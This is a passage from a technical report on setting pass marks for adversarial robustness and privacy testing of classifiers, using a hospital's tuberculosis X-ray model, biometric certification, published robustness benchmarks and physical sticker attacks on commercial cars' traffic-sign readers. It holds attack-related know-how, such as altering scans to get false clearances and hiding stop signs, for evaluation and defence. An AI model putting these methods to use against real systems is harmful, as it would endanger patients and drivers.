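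These rules don't apply yet. The EU amended the Act in 2026 to postpone them, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate. A diagnostic model that counts as a medical device would normally belong to the second group.

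Numerical thresholds, if there are any, will probably appear in the harmonised standards. A provider that follows one of these standards is legally presumed to meet the requirement it covers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines for the standards in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only the one on quality management.

CEN and CENELEC's draft cybersecurity standard, *prEN 18282*, went out for comment in May 2026, with publication planned for January 2027. It has sections on adversarial testing, confidentiality testing and what to assume about the attacker's knowledge. The section on acceptance criteria is less than a page long, so it is unlikely to contain separate limits for scans, loans and road signs. The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation" but doesn't define "small". Where a technique isn't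 reasonably attainable, providers may use another measure if they justify it in their documentation.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to speed up the AI standards by skipping the final vote on drafts that get a positive result at the comment stage. They will address the comments in the next revision, so an objection to the acceptance criteria might not change the first version.

The robustness standard is further behind. *AI trustworthiness framework*, the project page of the German standards institute DIN, gives 4 August 2026 as the start date. *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, already lists ISO/IEC 24029, an international series on assessing the robustness of neural networks, as published. But only harmonised standards give a provider the presumption of conformity.

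US authorities also leave thresholds to the organisation. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* of 2023 explicitly does not prescribe a risk tolerance. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews medical devices before they go on sale, expects manufacturers of connected devices to provide a threat model and security test results. Its draft guidance of January 2025 on AI-enabled device software lists data poisoning, model inversion and model evasion among the threats to consider. Neither this draft nor the FDA's cybersecurity guidance sets a general perturbation budget or maximum leakage, so a manufacturer has to propose and defend its own limits.

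A single perturbation budget set in law would make little sense, because a change of 8/255 affects a photograph and a loan file very differently. But if the law requires only what is "appropriate", a provider can run the tests first and then decide what was appropriate. The hospital should therefore write down all four choices, with reasons, before anyone sees a result.

### Pass marks in biometric testing

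Face and fingerprint recognition already has numerical pass marks for presentation attacks, in which someone shows the sensor a fake such as a printed photograph or a silicone mask. The international standard for these tests, ISO/IEC 30107-3, covers how to test and report but not the security of the system as a whole (ISO, 2023). The US testing laboratory iBeta explains in *PAD Testing* (2022) that the standard doesn't set a pass mark. Laboratories and certification schemes set their own.

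When the laboratory tests a detector that only decides whether a live person is present, it reports the attack presentation classification error rate (APCER), the share of fakes of one type that the detector accepts as live. When it tests a complete system, it reports the impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR), the share of fakes of one type that the system accepts as the enrolled person.

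The table compares iBeta's limits for detectors in 2022 with those in the FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), from an industry group that develops alternatives to passwords:

| Test | Attacks | Highest acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| iBeta Level 1 | 6 types, with materials costing up to $30 each | 0% |
| iBeta Level 2 | 5 types, with materials costing up to $300 each | 1% |
| FIDO sign-in component, lower level | 6 basic types and 8 harder ones | 15% |
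| FIDO sign-in component, higher level | The same | 7% |
| FIDO remote identity check by face | The same | 7% for each type and 4% overall |

The percentages alone don't show whether a product that meets iBeta's 0% limit is harder to fool than one that meets FIDO's 15% limit, because the two schemes use different attacks and test different things. iBeta's Level 1 typically uses photographs, paper masks and short videos on a screen, while FIDO's harder attack types include latex masks. iBeta tests a detector, while FIDO tests a complete system.

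Both schemes limit the attacker's effort in terms a buyer can understand, either the cost of materials or the skill and equipment needed. iBeta also doesn't let clients choose the attacks. A hospital buying a classifier could ask that the vendor not choose them either, since the vendor could pick attacks that fail.

Even the stricter FIDO limits allow quite a few attacks to succeed. iBeta's figure of 2,100 presentations for a FIDO test works out at 150 for each type of attack. A system could accept ten of 150 latex masks (6.7%) and still meet the 7% limit, but its true acceptance rate could be as high as about 11% at 95% confidence.

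An attacker may also have several tries. The FIDO Alliance gives the example of a device that allows five before asking for something else, such as a PIN. If each try had an independent 7% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in five tries would be 30%. At 15% per try, it would be 56%. The real figures are probably lower, because a mask that fails once is likely to fail again, but a pass mark based on a single try can still understate the risk from repeated tries.

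A system could stop every mask by rejecting everyone, so FIDO also limits how often a system may reject the right person, to 5% or 7% depending on the level. The 2023 edition of the ISO standard introduced RIAPAR, which combines accepted attacks with rejected genuine users (Biometric Update, *ID R&D breaks down new biometric spoof evaluation metric RIAPAR*). A limit on a classifier's attack success rate likewise needs a minimum clean accuracy.

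The limits have also changed. In 2018, a FIDO draft required acceptance rates below 20% for most types of attack and below 50% for the rest. FIDO tightened this to 7% in 2020, then added the 15% level in 2021. It also added deepfake videos to the attacks in 2023, and iBeta has since introduced a Level 3 for sophisticated, targeted attacks, according to Biometric Update's *iBeta's biometric presentation attack detection testing levels up*. The limits probably reflect what products could achieve as well as how much risk was acceptable. Because limits change, a certificate needs a date and a version number, and a pass mark for a classifier would need them too.

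### How many trials a pass mark needs

Suppose the hospital attacks scans from 300 different patients, all of which the model had classified correctly, and the attack never succeeds. If the attack's true success rate were p, the probability of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is 0.99%. The hospital can therefore say with 95% confidence that this attack would succeed on fewer than 1% of similar scans. After n trials without a success, the 95% upper limit is approximately 3/n.

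The calculation covers only the attack the hospital ran. If the model masks its gradients, PGD could fail on all 300 scans, and the hospital would report a success rate below 1% for a model that a slightly different attack could fool easily. Testing 3,000 scans would lower the reported limit to 0.1% without making the model any safer.

The trials also have to be independent. If the 300 scans came from 60 patients with five each, and the attack always had the same result on all of one patient's scans, the hospital would have only 60 trials, and the upper limit would be 4.9%. Restarting PGD from 20 random points on the same scan makes the attack stronger but doesn't add trials.

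The FIDO Alliance uses a confidence level of 80% when it tests how often a system confuses two people, which changes the approximation to 1.61/n. At the lowest level, the laboratory compares 25 people with one another, which makes 300 pairs. If there are no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is 0.54%, below the 1% that FIDO allows. At 95% confidence, the limit would be almost 1%. The 300 comparisons aren't independent, because each person appears in 24 of them, so one person with an ordinary face could cause several errors.

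A system whose true error rate is exactly at the limit will pass about one test in five at 80% confidence and one in 20 at 95%. 80% confidence may be acceptable for unlocking a phone, but 95% seems a more reasonable minimum for a classifier that clears people of tuberculosis.

Requiring no successes at all is the cheapest test, but it fails many good models. The table gives three tests that each show, with 95% confidence, that an attack's success rate is below 1%:

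| Successes allowed | Scans needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.1% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% | 32% |
| 4 | 913 | Over 99% | 52% |

In a test of 299 scans, even a model with a tenth of the permitted error rate fails a quarter of the time. FIDO's requirements note that this is why vendors aim for error rates much lower than the limit.

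Testing again with new scans after an unlucky failure raises the chance of passing a model that should fail. A model whose true rate was exactly 1% would have a 14% chance of passing at least one of three tests, compared with 5% for a single test. If the hospital wants to allow retests, it should say so in advance and make each test stricter.

### Absolute, relative and expected-loss limits

The statistics show whether a model meets a limit, but someone still has to choose the limit.

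An absolute limit, like FIDO's 7%, is easy to check and treats every vendor equally, but it can be stricter than any current model can meet. The best CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench have a robust accuracy of about 74% at a perturbation budget of 8/255, so no model on the leaderboard would meet a 90% requirement. A developer facing such a limit might be tempted to test with a weaker attack or a smaller budget.

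A relative limit compares the model with a baseline. The hospital could require that each new version be no easier to attack than the current one, which helps catch updates that weaken the model. But if each version may be one percentage point worse than the last, the model could get ten points worse over ten updates, so the baseline should stay fixed. The baseline also shouldn't be too weak, because almost any hardened model will beat an ordinary network with a robust accuracy of zero.

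The attacker's easiest alternative can be a better baseline for a threshold. If sending a healthy friend to the X-ray appointment works half the time, cutting the success rate of altered X-ray files from 10% to 1% would do little to stop people who want a false result.

An expected-loss limit starts from the harm. The expected number of successful attacks in a year is the number of attempts multiplied by the success rate. Suppose the hospital will accept one false clearance from an altered file every 20 years, or 0.05 a year. With one attempt a year, the attack may succeed at most 5% of the time, and 59 scans without a success would be enough to show this with 95% confidence. If the number of attempts is uncertain, so is the limit:

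| Attempts a year | Highest acceptable success rate | Scans needed with no successes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50% | 5 |
| 1 | 5% | 59 |
| 10 | 0.5% | 598 |

Nobody knows how often people alter medical images to fool a classifier, so the hospital could defend any row of this table. Attempts may also increase once people learn that the attack works. This is a serious weakness, but the other kinds of limit share it because they rely on an unstated assumption about attackers.

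Calculating expected losses also means counting the harm a defence does. If hardening the model lowers its ordinary accuracy by one percentage point and the hospital reads 10,000 scans a year, the model would make 100 extra mistakes to prevent perhaps one false clearance. The defence would be worth it only if a false clearance did more than 100 times as much harm as a typical mistake. For this hospital, requiring scans to come straight from the X-ray machine would probably be better than hardening the model.

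Expected loss is a good basis for choosing the threshold, but it is an average, so the hospital should also set an absolute limit for each important group, such as patients with tuberculosis, and for anyone whose records are unusually exposed.

### Limits on membership leakage and the choice of ε

For membership inference, the hospital can base the threshold on how much it is willing to let an attacker learn. Suppose an employer thinks there is a 1% chance that an applicant's scan was in the training data, and the hospital doesn't want a positive result from the attack to raise this above 10%. That would raise the odds from 1:99 to 1:9, a factor of 11, so the attack's true-positive rate may be at most 11 times its false-positive rate. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attack may identify at most 1.1% of members.

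Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer count an attack as serious if it reaches 95% precision when 10% of the candidate records are members of the training set. This would be a very lenient pass mark. An attack meets the criterion only if its true-positive rate is at least 171 times its false-positive rate, so a model could pass even if an attack identified 17% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

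A limit at one false-positive rate isn't enough. In the earlier LiRA tests on pretrained CIFAR-10 models, the attack's true-positive rate stayed within the hospital's limit of 1.1% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. But when the attacker aimed for a false-positive rate of 0.001%, precision with a 1% prior averaged about 50%, far above the 10% the hospital would accept. The hospital should apply its factor of 11 at every false-positive rate it has enough data to measure, and do the same separately for the most exposed patients.

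Differential privacy makes this simpler because its limit holds at every false-positive rate, apart from the small allowance δ. Since a result can multiply the odds by at most e^ε, the hospital can set ε to the natural logarithm of its factor. For a factor of 11, ε is about 2.4. If one patient may have contributed up to five scans, ε for each scan has to be about 0.48 to give that patient the same protection. This might reduce accuracy too much, in which case the hospital would have to accept a larger factor or collect more data.

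The hospital also has to choose δ. The usual value, about one divided by the number of records, would be 0.001 for 1,000 patients with one scan each. That is too high for a hospital, because a method that published the scan of one randomly chosen patient would satisfy the definition with δ = 0.001, however small ε was. With δ set to one in a million, the chance of such a method publishing any of the 1,000 patients' scans would be at most 0.1%.

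## Whether robustness holds against new attacks and new data

A pass mark applies to one attack, one budget and one set of inputs, and a working model will meet others. Suppose the hospital's hardened tuberculosis model passes a test with AutoAttack at 4/255. The result could fail to carry over for five reasons:

| What changes | Example at the hospital |
|---|---|
| The inputs | New scans from the same clinic and the same machine |
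| The attack | A different search method with the same limit of 4/255 |
| The budget | An attacker who changes pixels by up to 8/255 |
| The kind of change | A warped image or a shadow instead of small changes to each pixel |
| The source of the data | Scans from another hospital, with other patients and another machine |

### New scans from the same clinic

An adversarially trained network often resists attacks on its training images much better than attacks on new ones. Song and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model against perturbations of up to 8/255, and its accuracy under attack was almost 50 percentage points lower on new images than on training images. On unaltered images, the difference was 13 points.

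Part of this gap tends to appear late in training. Robust accuracy first rises on both training and new images, then keeps rising on the training images while it falls on new ones. Researchers call this robust overfitting. Accuracy on unaltered new images may still be improving at that stage, so a developer who watches only that figure won't notice the decline. The usual remedy is to attack a separate set of validation scans during training and keep the version of the model that does best against those attacks. Using the hospital's test scans for this would make the final score too high.

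A simplified model shows why robust learning seems to need more data. Suppose each of 10,000 pixels is on average 0.05 brighter or darker than mid-grey in tuberculosis scans and shifted equally far the other way in healthy ones. Each pixel also varies independently, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The classifier learns each pixel's weight by averaging its training scans, with the signs reversed for healthy ones. For a budget of 8/255, the expected results are:

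| Training scans | Accuracy on new scans | Robust accuracy on new scans |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Almost 100% | Under 1% |
| 10 | Almost 100% | 27% |
| 20 | Almost 100% | 93% |

Training on few scans leaves a large random error in every weight. Like the noise from private training, these errors mostly cancel on an ordinary scan but add up under attack. A model trained on real scans would need far more than 20 examples, because neighbouring pixels vary together and the disease looks different in different patients.

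More data does help real networks. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) cites a study that trained CIFAR-10 networks on large synthetic datasets. Robust accuracy rose with model and dataset size but levelled off near 90%, partly because some of the attacked images also fooled people.

### Other attacks and other budgets

How much accuracy falls under a stronger attack depends on the model. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, attacked several CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255. A network trained against changes of 1/255 kept 45.27% accuracy under FGSM but only 20.50% under PGD, the stronger attack. The accuracy of a network trained at 8/255 fell from 52.39% to 43.10%.

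PGD can mislead in the same way. *Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) compared many forms of adversarial training. Two of them, PART and SCORE, had almost the same accuracy under PGD, at 42.98% and 42.73%. Under AutoAttack, PART's accuracy was 41.22% and SCORE's was 32.70%. A hospital that compared the two using only PGD would have had little reason to prefer either.

To measure the effect of the budget, Hou and Liu trained one network at each of five budgets and tested all of them at every budget with PGD. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10:

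| Training budget | No attack | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.09% | 57.86% | 8.94% | 0.14% | 0.00% |
| 1/255 | 93.09% | 86.80% | 76.80% | 51.01% | 20.50% |
| 2/255 | 91.11% | 85.81% | 79.28% | 61.39% | 28.68% |
| 4/255 | 88.51% | 83.92% | 78.61% | 65.51% | 36.57% |
| 8/255 | 84.07% | 80.27% | 75.82% | 65.71% | 43.10% |

Hou and Liu conclude that robustness learned at one budget carries over poorly to others, but the table supports a milder conclusion. Any model does worse against larger changes, so the fair comparison is within each column, against the model trained for that column's budget. At 8/255, the model trained at half the test budget scores 6.5 points lower than the matched model, while at 4/255 the model trained at twice the test budget does no worse. Large mismatches do cause large losses. If the hospital is unsure how large a change an attacker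 might make, training for the larger plausible budget loses less than training for one that turns out to be far too small.

Their solution is a single network that takes the expected budget as an extra input and adjusts its internal features to match. Its accuracy averaged 74.66% over the five test budgets when the testers supplied the correct one. Defenders don't know an attacker's budget in advance, so the 73.14% it averaged with the input fixed at 8/255 is more realistic. That is still higher than the 69.79% of the ordinary network trained at 8/255. But on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set of photographs, the larger version of the new network had 21.82% accuracy at 8/255, against 39.61% for a network trained at that budget alone.

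### Other kinds of change

Small changes to each pixel are only one way to alter an image. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, built attacks that add fog or snow, warp the image, or alter it in the compressed form that JPEG files use. These attacks still use gradients. In the snow attack, for example, the attacker uses them to adjust the brightness and direction of the snowflakes to increase the model's loss. Light snow adjusted this way harmed the model's performance more than heavy random snow.

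They tested these attacks on models trained on 100 ImageNet classes and scored each model relative to models trained against the attack being tested. A score of 100 means it did as well as those models. Past a certain point, training against larger L∞ perturbations made the models less robust to other kinds of attack on average. Raising the L∞ training budget from 4/255 to 32/255 increased the score against L∞ attacks from 72.1 to 88.1, but the average score against six other kinds of attack fell from 42.3 to 31.8.

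A later version of the paper, by Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019, revised 2023), extended the tests to the whole of ImageNet and used eight attacks that the models had not trained against. The last column below gives the accuracy under whichever of the eight did the most damage:

| Model | No attack | L∞, 4/255 | Average of the eight attacks | Worst of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
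| ResNet-50, trained on L∞ attacks | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% | 0.7% |
| ResNet-50, trained on L2 attacks | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% | 0.3% |
| ConvNeXt-base, trained on L∞ attacks | 76.1% | 58.0% | 22.3% | 2.5% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, ordinary training | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% | 0.0% |
| DINOv2, large version | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% | 14.2% |

Adversarial training gives the ResNet-50 some protection against attacks that weren't used in its training. But the L∞ score is a poor predictor of robustness to other attacks when the models differ in design. DINOv2, trained on a large collection of unlabelled images, has about a quarter of ConvNeXt-base's L∞ robustness but does better on the other eight attacks.

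Averaging over several attacks overstates robustness. ConvNeXt-base averages 22.3% accuracy across attacks, but only 2.5% when an attacker overlays coloured polygons. A hospital that tests several kinds of change should report the share of scans the model classifies correctly under all of them.

### Training on several kinds of change

An obvious response is to train on more than one kind of attack. Wang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack, using an L∞ budget of 8/255 and an L2 budget of 128/255:

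| Training | No attack | L∞ | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ attacks only | 84.32% | 44.37% | 56.99% |
| L∞ and L2, with the two losses averaged | 85.61% | 39.48% | 61.34% |
| MSD, which follows the more damaging norm at each step | 82.91% | 46.08% | 58.97% |
| Generalist, L∞ and L2 | 86.94% | 46.24% | 65.09% |
| Generalist, L∞, L2 and unaltered images | 88.03% | 43.23% | 63.40% |

Averaging the losses raises L2 robustness by 4.4 points but lowers L∞ robustness by 4.9 points. Generalist, Wang and colleagues' method, avoids this tradeoff. It trains a separate copy of the network for each task, averages the copies' parameters into a shared network, and periodically restarts the copies from it. Adding a third copy for unaltered images raises ordinary accuracy by a point but lowers robustness to L∞ attacks by 3 points. On ImageNet, the two-norm version gained less than 2 points on either norm over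 standard adversarial training.

The "union" score of 55.67% reported for the two-norm version is the average of its accuracies under the two attacks. Elsewhere, the word usually means the share of images classified correctly under both attacks. Against an attacker who can use either norm, accuracy would be at most 46.24%.

Training against attacks in two norms also does not prepare a model for snow or a warped image. Kang and colleagues found that training against more attacks did not easily improve robustness to unforeseen ones. *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation*, by Lin, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), says that purifiers cope better with unseen attacks than adversarial training does, but that most depend on a generative model trained on one type of data. The paper's new purifier needs no such model, but it still has to be tested against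 an adaptive attack.

### Data from somewhere else

Scans from a second hospital may differ in contrast, noise and the patients they show. In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested 706 robust models on 23 similar kinds of data shift, including fog, blur and photographs from other collections. They attacked the shifted images with perturbations of the size each model had been trained to resist. Under L∞ attacks, robust accuracy fell by an average of 18 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 27 on ImageNet.

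Some of that fall is ordinary error. The top CIFAR-10 model classified 93.2% of the usual test images correctly and 76.0% of the shifted ones. Its robust accuracy fell from 70.7% to 44.4%. These figures imply that the attack succeeded on 24% of correctly classified images before the shift and 42% after it, so the images the model still got right were easier to attack.

Li and colleagues also found that robust accuracy on the usual test images predicts robust accuracy on shifted ones, roughly along a straight line. Li and colleagues point out that earlier evidence for such a line came from only 39 models and three shifts. To see how useful it is, draw a line through just two of their CIFAR-10 models, the one at 70.7% and one at 43.3%, and use it to predict four others. The last column covers six attacks that the models had not trained against:

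| Model | Usual test | Shifted data, predicted | Shifted data, measured | New attacks, predicted | New attacks, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 52.6% | 31.8% | 31.6% | 28.5% | 26.5% |
| HE | 53.8% | 32.6% | 32.4% | 29.0% | 46.2% |
| RST | 59.8% | 36.8% | 36.7% | 31.4% | 31.1% |
| HAT | 60.9% | 37.6% | 35.1% | 31.9% | 30.2% |

Scores on the usual test predict scores on shifted images very well, with each extra point on the usual test corresponding to about 0.7 points on the shifted images. Under new attacks, however, HE scores 17 points higher than the linear prediction. Gradient masking could explain some of that gap, because the six attacks were not adapted to each model. Li and colleagues report more generally that robustness to norm-limited changes correlates poorly with robustness to other kinds of changes.

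An average over many shifts can also hide a severe failure on one of them. HAT is only 2.5 points below the line, but Gaussian noise cut its robust accuracy by 46 points, compared with 9 for the average model. A hospital with a noisy scanner would care far more about the drop under noise than about the average.

In Li and colleagues' results, averaged over shifted data and new attacks, the most robust model keeps 57% of its usual robust accuracy and the least robust keeps 58%. They see diminishing returns because the most robust models lose the most percentage points, but there is little sign of this in relative terms. Progress on the standard benchmark does partly carry over. However, the loss is large enough that they expected existing methods to reach no more than 43% robust accuracy on shifted ImageNet data.

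The hospital can't use this line for X-rays. It would have to fit its own, using several models and labelled scans from the second hospital, and it could use those scans to test its chosen model directly. Such a line is more useful to a developer with dozens of candidate models, who could run the demanding tests on a few and estimate the results for the rest.

*Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think*, a 2023 study, found that one model's advantage over another can disappear when a shift in the data becomes only slightly stronger. Testing two models on one set of scans from one other hospital therefore can't establish which copes better with shifted data in general.

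Hardening a model may make it worse at handling ordinary shifts in the data. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) tested 55 ImageNet models and found a trade-off between adversarial and natural robustness among models with the same architecture. If the hospital is mainly worried about a new scanner, it should test both the hardened and the ordinary model on that scanner's images before assuming the hardened one is safer.

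### The effect of data, size and architecture

Zimmerli and colleagues compared 36 image models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They measured how often random colour changes, geometric overlays, corruptions and changes of artistic style turned a right answer into a wrong one. Models with ten times as much training data had a failure rate 3.2 points lower. But larger models usually have more training data, and when the team separated the two, the effect of data shrank to 0.46 points, while ten times as many parameters still lowered the rate by 12.5 points.

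None of the attacks used gradients, so these results reflect ordinary robustness more than worst-case robustness. The largest DINOv2 model had the lowest failure rate of the 36, at 10.3%, with the next largest close behind. But in Kaufmann and colleagues' tests, the large DINOv2 model kept only 15.3% accuracy against PGD, a gradient-based attack, at 4/255. A hospital shouldn't take a big pretrained model's tolerance of fog and blur as evidence that it resists attacks.

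Zimmerli and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 models on images with geometric overlays. This made the models robust to overlays of other shapes and sizes, but not to overlays in unfamiliar colours.

Few hospitals will train a large model from scratch. They are more likely to fine-tune a pretrained one on a small dataset, and *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) examines this approach. The study fine-tuned 40 pretrained networks on each of six small datasets, using every combination of two adversarial training losses and three amounts of retraining. It then tested the resulting models on 23 types of perturbation. Twelve were AutoAttack's four attacks under each of three norms, and eleven were everyday problems such as blur and snow.

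The best combination was a convolutional network, which processes an image through small local filters. It was first trained on labelled photographs from 22,000 classes, and then all its parameters were retrained with TRADES. It scored 19.79 out of a possible 30, or 66% accuracy averaged over the datasets and the five groups of tests. That average overstates how well the model handles unfamiliar changes, because one group was unaltered images and another was L∞ attacks at 4/255, which every model had trained against.

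For a hospital with little computing power, the advice is instead to start from a network that was pretrained adversarially. These networks gave the best results when the team retrained only the last layer, or retrained the whole network for just five passes over the data.

Network size also affected how strongly results on different groups of perturbations were correlated, with an average correlation of 0.85 among large networks and 0.61 among small ones. The study ignored the sign of each correlation, so a trade-off, where networks that do better on one group do worse on another, would raise the average as much as agreement would. Even so, the weaker correlation gives a hospital that needs a small network, perhaps to run inside an X-ray machine, more reason to test each kind of perturbation separately.

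### From photographs to medical scans, tables and malware

Nearly all of this evidence comes from photographs, and some of the patterns don't hold on other kinds of data. Hou and Liu repeated their budget experiment on a classifier of news articles, using an attack that swaps words for similar ones. On photographs, the best model at each budget was usually the one trained for it, but on text, the model trained for the largest budget was the best of the ordinary models at every budget from moderate upwards.

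Malware detection can lose robustness more sharply than image classification when attacks exceed those used in training. Gmail's hardened file-type router failed nearly every time an attacker changed more bytes than its training had covered, whereas a CIFAR-10 network trained against perturbations of up to 4/255 keeps more than a third of its accuracy at 8/255.

Rajhans and Khawarey (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Adversarial Robustness and Explainability Drift in Cybersecurity Classifiers*, tested small neural networks that use tabular data to detect phishing addresses and network intrusions. They scaled every feature to a standard deviation of 1 and allowed changes of up to 0.3. FGSM lowered the phishing detector's accuracy from 91% to 30%, while PGD lowered it to about 72%.

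Athalye and colleagues list a one-step attack beating a many-step attack among their warning signs. Rajhans and Khawarey attribute this result to how PGD's projection interacts with the scaled features, but the settings suggest a simpler cause. PGD took ten steps of 0.01, so it could move a feature by only about 0.1, which is a third of the budget, while FGSM used all of it.

The study's results for hardened models have a similar problem. After adversarial training, the intrusion detector was right 73% of the time without an attack, but its reported average accuracy under PGD was 92%. A working attack can't raise accuracy, because the attacker can always leave the input unchanged, so the study doesn't show that hardening works. It does show that gradient attacks easily fool tabular classifiers, at least if an attacker can change every feature freely. One of the features, the number of dashes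 in a web address, can only change by whole numbers.

Medical images probably present the hardest version of the problem. The cancer-imaging results showed that ordinary medical classifiers are vulnerable, but not how a hardened one would do at another hospital. Medical training sets are often small, which makes robust overfitting more likely, and the signs of disease can be fainter than the changes an attacker may make. The closest comparison in size is the six small datasets in *A Guide to Robust Generalization*, none of which is medical. On two of them, one of everyday objects and one of satellite images, the best model stayed above 80% in every group of tests.

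The hospital can get a useful answer from a fairly small sample. If it runs the same attack on 200 of its own scans and 200 from a second hospital, the difference in robust accuracy has a margin of error of about 10 points. That is small enough to detect a fall of 18 points, the average on CIFAR-10.

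## From the tested model to the working system

A robustness score usually describes a classifier on its own. In use, the classifier is one part of a system that prepares its inputs and acts on its outputs, and the other parts can make an attack harder or easier.

Suppose someone alters a chest X-ray to get a clean result from the tuberculosis model. If the hospital's software shrinks each scan before classifying it, averaging neighbouring pixels may remove the alteration, unless the attacker planned for this. Human review can also help. For the linear model, an attacker needed a change of 7.5/255 to lower one scan's confidence from 95% to 50%. If a radiologist reads every scan that scores above 20%, the attacker has to lower the confidence below 20%, which takes about 11/255. An attacker limited to 8/255 could get the same model's score below 50% but would not avoid the radiologist's review.

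A system can also be weaker than its best component. In Gmail's malware filter, an attacker could avoid a scanner by fooling the unhardened router in front of it. Extra sources of data help only if the attacker can't reach them. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, a 2026 paper, studies cars that share what they detect. In a simulation, one car sent false data that shifted the apparent positions of other vehicles by at most half a metre. This was enough to make the receiving car brake on a clear road or drive into a stopped vehicle.

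### Traffic signs and commercial cars

In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) printed altered speed-limit signs that fooled a production car's sign reader as the car drove past. This showed that such attacks could work on a commercial system, but not how many systems were vulnerable.

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four car models from leading US brands. They chose three published attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, which use stickers meant to stop a detector from finding a sign and had previously worked as transfer attacks. The team designed each attack on two public detectors and printed stickers for a stop sign and a 25 mph sign. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits and one recognised both, which gave 30 combinations of attack,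 detector, car and sign. They drove past each altered sign three times, at 5 mph on the roof of a car park.

The attack worked every time in two of the 30 combinations and never in the other 28. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. Both successes were against the same car's stop-sign function, which the other four stickers failed to fool. The transfer rates in the original papers did not predict which attacks would work. FTE had the highest published rate, 89.8%, but failed on every car, while RP2 had a rate of 18.9% and produced one of the two successes.

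The two averages measure different things. The original papers mostly counted individual camera frames on research models, whereas Wang and colleagues counted whole approaches to a sign, checking whether the car displayed it when the driver needed it. Three drives are also too few to rule out an attack, because one that worked 60% of the time would still fail all three in about 6% of such tests.

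### Why hiding a sign is harder than faking one

Wang and colleagues suggest that part of the gap comes from how cars store signs. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars kept the sign in memory the whole time. They cleared a stop sign, or displayed a new speed limit, only when they passed its position.

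An attack that hides a sign from such a car has to succeed every time the car could detect the sign, while an attack that fakes a sign has to succeed only once. Suppose the car has five chances to detect a sign, and an attack has an independent 80% chance of success at each. The hiding attack works 0.8⁵ of the time, or about 33%, and the faking attack works 1 − 0.2⁵ of the time, or more than 99.9%.

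The five outcomes aren't independent, because the sticker and the weather stay the same throughout the approach. If the attack succeeded either at all five moments or at none, both figures would be 80%. The true values probably lie between 80% and the figures that assume independence.

Wang and colleagues turned this reasoning into two metrics. They divide the approach into n stretches of road and measure the attack's success rate fᵢ in each:

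hiding = ∏ fᵢ^(m/n)

faking = 1 − ∏ (1 − fᵢ)^(m/n)

Here m is the number of separate chances to store the sign. It equals d/(v·t), where d is the distance at which the car can first detect the sign, v is the car's speed and t is the time it needs to store a sign. The table applies the hiding formula to white-box attacks on research models, averaged over several speeds and storage times:

| Attack | Average success per frame | Estimated success against a car with memory |
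|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

The average success rate is misleading. FTE, for example, worked on 88.9% of frames within 5 metres of the sign but on only 3.1% between 15 and 20 metres, where the car would almost certainly read and store the sign.

Accounting for memory can also reverse which attack looks stronger. Measured frame by frame, the white-box version of SIB was about three times as good at hiding signs as at faking them. With memory included, its estimated success rate was 45.1% for hiding and 87.6% for faking. The team tried only hiding attacks on the four cars, so this reversal is unconfirmed there.

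Memory can't fully explain the cars' resistance, because the one car without it withstood all six stickers and the car that two of them fooled had it. The slow driving may also have helped. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres to a sign at 5 mph, compared with less than 4 seconds at 30 mph. By the team's formula, a car with memory therefore has about six times as many chances to store the sign at the slower speed, so the same stickers might work more often on a normal road.

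### Worst-case testing without an attacker

Preprocessing can also make a test misleading. In *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment*, Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues (2026) studied a classifier at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. It helps operators align a crystal that steers stray particles out of the beam and into an absorber. As the crystal turns, two monitors record particle losses, and the classifier labels each window of the signal as aligned, partly aligned or not aligned.

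The concern is noise rather than sabotage, so the team used adversarial attacks to find out whether plausible noise could ever change a label. They based the perturbation budget on recordings of normal operation. Noise of up to 10% of each signal's standard deviation had to be common to both monitors, because they respond to the same beam. Another 2% could differ between them.

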